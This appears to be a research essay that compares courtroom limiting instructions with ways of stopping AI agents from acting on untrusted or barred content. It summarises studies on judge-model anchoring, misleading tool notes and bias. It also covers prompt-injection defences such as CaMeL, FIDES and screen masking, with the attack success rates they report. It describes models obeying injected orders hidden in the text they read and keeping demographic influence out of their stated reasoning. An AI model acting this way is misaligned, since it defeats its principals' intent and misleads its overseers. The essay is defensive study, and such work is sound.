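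These considerations don't predict every decision. Some laws impose a longer sentence on people with earlier convictions, and the Supreme Court has let jurors hear about those convictions before deciding guilt, with an instruction to use them only for sentencing. A judge could often wait until after the verdict to reveal them, with little extra effort. The Court's decisions also set only a constitutional minimum, so trial judges may order separate trials or exclude prejudicial evidence even when the Constitution doesn't require it.

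Separation is often much easier for the agent that pays invoices than for a court. Withholding the email about the supplier's insolvency does not require anyone to testify twice, so the usual reason for settling for an instruction is weak. Redacting the account number from the invoice, however, would also remove the warning sign that should make the agent stop and ask.

### Whether courts need the presumption

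When the Supreme Court approved the instruction it later rejected in *Bruton*, it argued that the jury system "makes little sense" unless jurors can follow clear instructions. In *Samia*, Thomas similarly warned that unnecessary exceptions would threaten large parts of criminal procedure. If courts assumed that every limiting instruction failed, they would have to exclude useful evidence or hold many more separate trials.

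Sklansky replies that courts can keep using instructions without pretending they always work. He thinks the pretence does its own harm. Lawyers who believe all instructions are useless have little reason to find out which ones work better, and judges tolerate senseless instructions because they seem no worse than the rest. If courts admitted that instructions work imperfectly, they could improve the wording and choose another remedy where an instruction is likely to fail.

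The history of *Bruton* supports Sklansky on this point. The Court has recognized since 1968 that instructions can't be trusted for one important class of evidence, and joint trials have continued. They made up almost a third of federal criminal trials in the five years before *Richardson*. Kagan wrote in *Samia* that the government could not name a case in which applying *Bruton* to confessions like Stillwell's had caused administrative problems. But the exception covers only a narrow class of evidence. A rule that required judges to estimate how likely each instruction is to fail would be much harder to apply, and the repeated disputes over edited confessions suggest that it might cause a lot of litigation.

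## Telling or training a language model to disregard information

Language models are easier to test than jurors because a researcher can show one model the same case with and without a barred fact, and repeat this thousands of times with no memory carried over between runs. But the studies so far have used very different kinds of information, from old test scores to stories of hardship, and few of them test a model without the information, with it, and with it plus an instruction to disregard it.

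### Scores from an earlier round

Many companies use one language model to grade what another has written. If a text scores too low, the writing model revises it and the grader scores it again. The earlier score often stays in the grader's context, although the grader should judge the new draft on its own merits.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score affects the next one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In the clean condition, the model received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the exposed condition, it also received the attempt number, an earlier score and a statement that the text was a revision. The researchers picked the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. A third condition mentioned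 the revision but gave no score. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained 185,271 valid scores.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.74 |
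| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.19 |

The table compares the exposed condition with the clean one. The drop in average score is statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but neither of the two increases in acceptance is significant. Scores fell by similar amounts for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but acceptance fell almost three times as much for Qwen, probably because more of its scores were close to 4.

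These graders resemble the judges whose damages awards followed a settlement demand, but the size of the earlier score didn't always matter. For one piece of creative writing, the probability that GPT-4.1's score would begin with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when it saw an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have been responding more to the fact that the text had already failed once than anchoring on the number.

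The graders could not know that the score was random. A real earlier score would be weak evidence about a revised text, so using it was not irrational. Using it still violated the independence people expect of a grader, so the score was relevant but unauthorized.

### What a warning changed

Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning that told the grader to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They tested it on GPT-4.1 with one of the summaries, along with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis.

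| Prompt | Average score, clean | Average score, exposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With the warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning raised the grader's scores but did not reduce the influence of the earlier score. The warned grader scored higher even when there was no earlier score to disregard. Measured against that clean score, the drop was as large as it had been without the warning, and residual influence is about 107%. Measured against the plain prompt's two scores, the warned grader's 4.04 lies about midway, which gives a residual influence of 47% and makes the warning appear to have removed half of the effect. A test of an instruction therefore needs a fourth condition, in which the decision-maker receives the instruction but not the barred information. The jury experiment about the shooting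 in a bar lacked a similar control.

Under the plain prompt, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The warning removed this effect, although the presence of an earlier score still influenced the new one.

The same warning worked better on data from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it came from an earlier check. Under the plain prompt, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. This was a significant improvement, though the 95% confidence interval still includes a loss of about 5 points. For another 222 messages, the label shown was the classifier's own mistake. Seeing it made GPT-4.1 about 16 points more likely to repeat the mistake under the plain prompt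 and 8 points more likely with the warning, so about half of the effect remained.

A single summary isn't enough to show that warnings fail on numerical scores in general, and the better results come from one model and one company's messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend any prompt for general use. They would leave the earlier evaluation out of the context where the workflow allows it.

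### Reports that look official

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when a model can check a claim against evidence it already has. They asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, and supplied notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes on flawed code gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, while some notes on repaired code raised a false alarm that the check was missing. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, in 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

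False assurances reduced the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 75% with true notes to 64%. In later tests, four of seven models lost between 13 and 19 points when given false assurances. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They made deepseek-chat more likely to clear repaired code, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it missed the false assurances in the audits mainly because it did not check them.

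Liu and Gao chose the best of four prompt wordings, which presented each assurance in the notes as a claim that still needed checking. It raised detection from 64% to 82% on the code used to choose it, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which could easily be chance. They had more success with a separate request that checked every note and gave the auditor the results, including a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on new code with hypotheses fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

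Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly relied on official-looking statements. Four models checked whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. They had the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and could usually infer from these that one had replaced the other. Some also saw an official-looking record that listed the cited document as in force because the researchers had deleted the entry for its replacement. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

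| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models also caught fewer superseded documents when the record stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although the improvement for Claude was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13. The warning also made the models that recovered rely less on the record where it was right, so they went back to flagging documents that it correctly listed as still in force.

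Both studies show how easily an official-looking statement can displace better evidence in the same context. They do not test whether models follow an instruction to disregard information, because the models were not told to avoid using the notes or the record.

### Stories of hardship

Emotional appeals have had much less effect. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models nine cases from lending, emergency medicine and university grade appeals. In one, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage but has a credit score of 672, below the required 680. One version added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship and marked it as inadmissible. Another added a neutral passage of similar length, for example about a botanical garden. The emotional version changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The change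 for individual models ranged from −2.6 to +1.1 points.

Chun and Elkins describe this effect as roughly a hundred times smaller than comparable effects in people, and cite the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues as the closest human parallel. The comparison is weak because the meta-analysis covered inadmissible evidence, such as evidence of guilt, rather than emotional appeals, and because nobody has tested people on these nine cases.

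The experiment also doesn't show that the models were good at obeying an order to disregard information. When Chun and Elkins removed the order and simply labelled the story as the applicant's statement, the story's effect was still only about one point and not significant. As in the bar-shooting experiment with mock jurors, there was almost no influence for the order to remove.

The cases were also unusually clear. To approve the mortgage, a model had to break an explicit rule about a number it could read. Three other cases with vaguer criteria produced an average shift of 2.3 points, and the one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress" produced a shift of 8.2. Neither shift is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the second reaches almost 18 points, so emotional material could matter more where the decision-maker has discretion.

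*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a harder case, repeating an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. Others read about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These details had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. GPT-4o decided the case 100 times, and its decisions did not differ significantly between the two defendants. It also followed the supplied precedent more closely than the judges did.

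Nobody told the judges or GPT-4o to disregard sympathy, so this experiment also measures only the effect of exposure. It covers a single case, and a defendant's remorse might be evidence of his earlier state of mind. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. Law students also ignored sympathy in the same experiment, and experienced judges' willingness to depart from a rule may be one of their strengths.

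GPT-4o's result did not hold for every model. Of eight further runs, using four models that could read all the documents in full, three showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one showed the reverse, and four showed none. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received some documents as summaries, but they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full. The choice of defendant did make a significant difference when they asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge.

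### Whether the material or the task makes the difference

These studies suggest that material that looks like evidence influences models' decisions more than emotive material does. An earlier score, an analyser's assurance and an official record all influenced decisions, while stories of hardship mostly did not. This inference rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, and several results count against it.

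The models didn't follow everything that looked like evidence. They checked false alarms and often rejected them, although a false alarm has the same form as a false assurance. Their response depended on whether the claim gave them a reason to look further or to stop.

Emotional material sometimes influences models too, as with the models that favoured the sympathetic defendant. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models on simulated juries formed early impressions that later material did not easily change, and their decisions partly reflected affinity and ideology.

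The pattern could also come from the tasks. Most of the emotional appeals appeared in cases with fixed thresholds, whereas grading an essay or auditing code leaves more room for judgment. Chun and Elkins have a little evidence for this. When they added stories that hinted at facts favourable to the applicant, decisions shifted by only 0.3 points, even though the stories resembled evidence. The interval is wide, about 7 points either way, but the result fits the idea that a firm rule protects a decision from both emotional appeals and stories that resemble evidence. Judges also seemed to do better when a structured test limited what they had to weigh.

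A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the material and the task independently. Models would decide loan applications under either a strict threshold or a vague standard, with either a hardship story or a barred credit report in the context. If the material matters most, the credit report should have the larger effect under both rules. If the task matters most, the story and the report should both affect decisions under the vague standard, and neither should under the threshold.

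Both explanations imply the same danger for the agent that pays invoices. The message about the supplier's insolvency is strong evidence, and the agent would be free to use it under a policy of paying "at a reasonable time", but not under a policy of paying on the due date.

A model that ignores a plea can still obey an order. When Chun and Elkins inserted a one-line order to approve regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models complied, and outcomes shifted by 51 points.

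### Prompts that pass only a simple test

Race and sex are not evidence of a candidate's ability, and companies have worked hard to stop models from using them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models screened CVs that were identical except for details, such as a name, that signalled the candidate's race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The instructions seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where the difference in interview rates between groups was close to zero.

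The researchers then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. The main results all come from prompts that included an instruction against bias, so they show that race and gender influenced decisions despite the instruction, but not how much the instruction reduced that influence.

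The models' explanations didn't reveal the influence. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to neutralize the information inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. The researchers ran the model on texts associated with two groups, such as white and Black candidates, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which the model represents race. The midpoint between the two groups on that direction is *b*. While the model reads a CV, software replaces each activation *v* with

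v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The term v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If one group averages 3 on this measure and the other averages 1, the edit sets the value to 2 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In four open-weight models, this kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, signalled race, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

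The method has narrower uses than these results might suggest. It requires access to a model's internal workings, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It also needs many examples of the barred attribute, which exist for race but not for one supplier's insolvency. Because the edit applies to every token at every layer, it works more like exclusion than limited admission, with no obvious way to let a fact determine the amount of a payment but not the recipient.

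### Training a model to respect sources

Training can also change how a model treats its sources. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. When instructions conflicted, the training examples taught the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, which is also the standard in the clean condition. Wu and colleagues (2025) added a marker to each token's embedding to show what kind of source the token came from, which the usual embedding doesn't record.

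A hierarchy of this kind ranks commands, so it gives a model grounds to refuse a command hidden in an invoice. It doesn't cover the message about the supplier's insolvency, because that message states a fact and contains no command.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models on a rule that covers facts as well. The agent must choose the option that the authorized evidence supports, whatever else is in the context. They studied agents that deal with outsiders on someone's behalf, such as a financial adviser that reads promotional material. The rule is meant to prevent *manipulative information uptake*, which occurs when other material displaces the authorized evidence as the basis for the agent's decision.

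For each training case, the researchers first determined the best option from the user's needs and the authorized evidence, and then added manipulative material. The model had to choose an option and cite evidence for its reasons. Its reward was

R = −1 + 1.5 D + 0.5 F

where D is 1 if the model chose the correct option and 0 otherwise, and F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the authorized evidence supports its stated reasons. A correct and fully supported decision earns 1, and a correct decision with no supported reasons earns 0.5. A wrong decision earns at most −0.5, however good its citations. The model produced several answers to each case, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

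The table shows how often each model chose the correct option in new cases with manipulative material. The middle column shows the results when the models were also prompted to reason about their loyalty to the user.

| Model | Plain prompt | Loyalty prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% |
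| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 82.6% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 87.4% | not trained |

Training helped all three small models, but for Qwen3-4B the prompt alone worked better. The two commercial models did best without any special training or prompt, and the loyalty prompt did not improve their decisions. Leading companies have since released newer models, so the figures in these studies are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

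The results do not include a condition without manipulation, so they can't show how much of the remaining error came from it. Some of it did, since GPT-5.5 changed financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. But Huang and colleagues report that most of the trained models' failures came from drawing the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence.

All the manipulative material in these cases was worthless as evidence, so a model that ignored it also made better decisions. The insolvency message is a harder case, because it is true and using it might save the company money. The reward formula could cover such cases, since it defines the correct option by what the authorized evidence supports rather than by what is true. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained to ignore misleading material would also ignore an accurate fact it was not allowed to use.

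After training, 91% to 99% of the support that the models cited was sound, partly because they gave fewer reasons. But the part of the reward that concerns reasons can score only those that a model writes down, and in the hiring tests the written reasons never included the information that had changed the decision.

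## Keeping unauthorized content away from the component that decides

Instructions and training are meant to change what the model does with barred content, but they leave that content in its context. A designer can instead keep the content out of the context, as a judge keeps excluded evidence from the jury. The deciding component's ability to disregard the content then no longer matters. This is difficult because the agent still has to get the amount from the invoice.

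### Leaving out what the task does not need

The simplest method is to pass on only the data that is needed. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a language model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits before each tool call. A model then extracts only that data from the result, so the agent never receives the rest. The agent would get only a sum and a due date from the invoice. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that removes anything a tool doesn't need from the agent's request to it. Such a filter could keep the supplier's insolvency out of a payment reference, but it could not stop the agent from delaying the payment because of the insolvency.

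Both filters are language models, so a hostile invoice might still cause the first one to extract the wrong amount. If the invoice arrives as structured data with named fields, ordinary code can copy the amount and drop everything else without interpreting any of it.

### One model plans and another reads

Many documents have no such fields, so some model has to read them. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a *privileged* model, which sees only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, and a *quarantined* model, which reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The privileged model refers to that content by a variable name, such as "notes", without seeing it.

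*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants some meeting notes summarized and the summary emailed to a colleague. The privileged model has software find the notes, the quarantined model summarize them and an email tool send the summary. A malicious note could spoil the summary but could not add a recipient.

Like a filter team, the quarantined model reads material so that the decision-maker doesn't have to. Investigators can trust what a filter team passes on, but the quarantined model's answers may be as unreliable as the text they came from, so the system has to keep track of where those answers originated.

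### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system built on this division. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in Python. The descriptions must specify the format of each tool's results, because the model has to write code for results it will never see.
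2. A special interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and what it depends on, and a value computed from others inherits their records.
3. When the program needs to understand a text, it calls the quarantined model. The answer becomes another value that depends on that text.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records of the arguments against a security policy and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

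The program can contain branches, for example to ask the user about any bill above $5,000. The invoice then influences which branch runs, but it cannot add a branch that the privileged model did not write.

### FIDES: labels and selective hiding

The planner in FIDES, a system from Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

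readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

FIDES can't determine which parts of the context influenced the planner, so it gives each of the planner's outputs the combined label of everything in the context. A single untrusted email would therefore make all later output untrusted. To prevent this, FIDES replaces a piece of data with a variable name whenever showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, an email's authenticated sender can stay visible while its body is hidden.

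If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. It can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed set of options. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits. A policy may let the planner act on such an answer but not on free text from the same email. The limit makes it hard to pass on an instruction, though even one bit can do harm, as in the earlier example of the confidential draft.

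FIDES has two basic checks. An action with real consequences requires a trusted context and trusted arguments, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

### The invoice under such a system

Suppose the user writes "pay this invoice to account B". A privileged model that has not seen the invoice could write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

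```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
amount  = ask_reader("Total due?", invoice, number)
due     = ask_reader("Due date?", invoice, date)
listed  = ask_reader("Account named?", invoice, account_number)
if listed != "B":
    stop_and_ask("The invoice names a different account.")
send_money(recipient="B", amount=amount, date=due)
```

| Value | Derived from | Integrity | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
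| "B" | User's request | Trusted | Recipient |
| `invoice` | Supplier's file | Untrusted | Reading by the quarantined model |
| `amount` | Invoice | Untrusted | Amount |
| `due` | Invoice | Untrusted | Date |
| `listed` | Invoice | Untrusted | Comparison with "B" |

The line about account C affects only the last value. It makes the program stop and ask a question, which the invoice is authorized to trigger, and the question contains no text from the invoice.

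If the user writes only "pay this invoice" and the program passes `listed` to `send_money` as the recipient, the interpreter refuses the call because the policy requires a trusted recipient. It would also refuse a genuine change of account.

The policy has to cover each argument separately, since a rule that every argument must be trusted would also block the amount. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) comes close to such a rule. It fixes the list of consequential actions before the agent reads anything. Code then allows a payment only if the user's request states both the recipient and the amount, so in this case the agent would have to ask the user to confirm the amount. The code derives these rules from the tool descriptions. In an earlier design, the agent's own model wrote the policy, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models tested.

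The message about the supplier's insolvency is harder to control with labels. It comes from inside the company, so its integrity label may well be "trusted", in which case the first FIDES check would let it through. The confidentiality label helps more, because once the planner opened the message, only the people in the confidential talks could receive anything it wrote. The system would then refuse a payment whose details reached the supplier. But this check applies only to tool calls, and an agent that read the message and delayed payment would make no call for the system to refuse. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap. Their guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

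### What these systems guarantee

For a single agent, CaMeL guarantees that every tool call follows the program that the privileged model wrote from trusted information. A line in an invoice therefore can't add a payment, even if it completely controls the quarantined model's answers. If a suitable policy reserves a value for trusted sources, the line can't supply that value either. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the amount is accurate or that a summary is good, and a false answer can still make the program take the wrong branch.

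These guarantees hold only if the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the policy protects the right arguments, and the labels are correct. Zhou and Zhang list accurate labels among the requirements for systems that track information between browsers, tasks and agents.

The tracking must also have no gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL's interpreter lost a label. They designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter does not lose labels in this way. A program can still declare an untrusted value trusted, but only through an explicit command, *endorse*, which a reviewer can find.

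In tests on banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the program had endorsed the file's contents. Without the endorsement, the interpreter blocked the attack, but it would have blocked a legitimate file too. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of case outside their system's scope. The user's request allows the file to determine who gets paid, so provenance no longer distinguishes a good payment from a bad one.

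The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. Their remedy sends instructions and data separately and uses an interpreter to reject any instruction derived from a tool's output. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies, and never with the remedy.

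GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in that test without any such protection, so the measured benefit against known attacks can be small for the strongest models. The case for these systems depends more on attacks that nobody has tried yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that, in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated.

### How many tasks the agent can still complete

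Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, to measure how much these defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the result that CaMeL's developers reported. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforces FIDES's policy with a different system. The rates below are for tasks without an attack.

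| Source of the result | Defence and test | Comparison | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | CaMeL, AgentDojo | 84% (no defence) | 77% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL without policy checks) | 37.5% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES, average of the four settings, GPT-4o | 84% (no defence) | 50% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES's policy | 83.7% (only AgentDojo's built-in defence) | 33.2% |
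| Xu and colleagues | CaMeL, 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 59.4% (no defence) | 24.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | CapLite, same models | 59.4% (no defence) | 28.1% |

The rows differ in models, tasks and policies, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Garby and colleagues' figure is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 27 points either way, because it comes from 16 tasks run three times each.

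Part of the lost performance comes from the planner's difficulty in working with data it can't see. Better models reduce this loss. With GPT-4o, FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planner, completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent subject to the same checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, that advantage grew from 8 to 16 points. In a separate test on industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One small model failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68% of runs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used an average of 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent and 17,000 for CapLite, partly because of repeated attempts to repair its programs.

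The rest of the drop in completed tasks is deliberate. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks as ones in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most of these. A more capable planner couldn't complete the blocked tasks unless the policy or the user's request changed.

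### When the agent works from a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. On a shop's page, the "Buy" button and a stranger's review are parts of one image, so a system has no separate fields to label. The effect of a click also depends on what is under the cursor, so a policy can't allow or block the action based on its name alone.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner never saw the screen. The planner had to write a program that anticipated every likely state, including cookie notices and failed clicks. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts per task, and 28% with one attempt. Misleading content on the screen could still steer the program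 into the wrong branch, and checks by additional models did not reliably prevent this.

Masking lets the planner see part of the screen. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide reviews, comments and advertisements behind labelled placeholders. The planner can query a quarantined model about a hidden region, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

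Someone has to decide which regions to cover. In their main experiments, Nikolić and colleagues assume that an honest site owner marks them. When they marked the regions by hand, they needed only 15 to 30 rules per site. *Secure-CUA* (2026) also relies on handwritten rules, with 18 entries for one forum program. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask site owners to label confidential content as well, so the planner receives a stranger's review or the user's saved card number only if it requests them. Their system blocked every attack in a test with 28 linked websites, and agents completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

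Many sites will not provide labels, so *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) has a language model write the rules in advance from the structure of a page or application. At that stage the model sees the length of each text but not the text itself. A region counts as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. Ordinary code then applies the rules whenever the agent opens such a page.

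If the system fails to mask a stranger's comment, untrusted text reaches the planner and the guarantee no longer holds. This is much worse than masking a harmless button, which may prevent the agent from completing the task. Seip and colleagues therefore start with the whole screen masked and reveal only what a rule identifies as trusted. The authorization table uses the same default.

They compared their method with the automatic version of Nikolić and colleagues' masking, which shows everything except what it identifies as untrusted. On web pages, with GPT-5.6-Luna writing the rules for both, the older method left 36.7% of untrusted free text visible and masked 4.7% of trusted content. The new method left no untrusted free text visible but masked 56.3% of trusted content. It also leaked none across the full test of 160 screens, which included desktop applications, but with a sample of that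 size, the true leak rate could still be nearly 2% of screens.

The next table shows what this caution costs in completed tasks, with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

| Agent | Tasks with planted instructions (65) | Ordinary desktop tasks (36) | Ordinary web tasks (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| Planner that never sees the screen | 18.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Screen masked by default | 86.2% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

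In the first column, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent on 46% of tasks in at least one of three runs, and never succeeded against the other two agents. Masking by default kept most of the agent's usefulness on these tasks, partly because the agent could check a hidden value, such as the name of a software package, against an independent trusted source before acting on it. It did much worse on the ordinary tasks, several of which required the agent to act on untrusted information it could not verify. In tests with GPT-5.6-Luna, masking by default also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

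This system protects integrity but not confidentiality, so it would not stop an agent from posting a secret on a public forum. Seip and colleagues also describe a request the system can't fulfil safely, which is to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often only the seller's description shows whether a laptop meets the condition, and the system masks that description as untrusted.

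## Letting untrusted content settle one part of a decision

An agent that buys a laptop has to learn from sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews, which are written by strangers. An agent that scores a submitted paper has to read the paper, and one that orders ingredients for a recipe has to follow the recipe. Excluding untrusted content would make these tasks impossible. The designer has to admit it for a limited purpose, as a court does with some evidence under Rule 105, and decide how much of the decision it may settle.

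### Swaying a judgment without giving an order

An agent reviewing a paper may score it too highly because the paper states that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this *judgment manipulation*. The agent must read the content to make its decision, and the content distorts that decision without containing an instruction. Their other example is a shopping agent that misjudges a product because of planted reviews.

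Systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's actions before it reads outside text, do not prevent this. The reviewing agent makes only the tool calls its user wanted, and enters a score in the right field, but the score is wrong. Qu and colleagues therefore define a separate requirement, Judgment Integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the document and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be any addition to the document that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. The agent meets the requirement if, for every such addition,

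J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the document with the addition. This amounts to comparing an exposed condition with a clean one and allowing no difference at all.

The definition is hard to apply. A language model may give the same paper different scores on two runs, so a tester would have to compare many scores from each condition. Someone must also decide which additions are irrelevant. A boast is easy to classify, but a report that a laptop's hinge broke within a month is good evidence if it came from a customer and worthless if it came from a competitor, even if the words are identical. Among the general-purpose defences that Qu and colleagues reviewed, only filters that remove planted instructions gave partial protection, and only when the manipulation takes the form of an instruction.

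### Ways to limit the influence

One way to limit the influence of untrusted content is to restrict the form of the answer. A model that reads laptop reviews might be allowed to return only a rating from 1 to 5, or to choose only among three laptops the user has shortlisted. Planted text then can't add a fourth laptop or a second purchase. It can still make the agent choose the worst of the three, so the protection depends on how acceptable that laptop is to the user.

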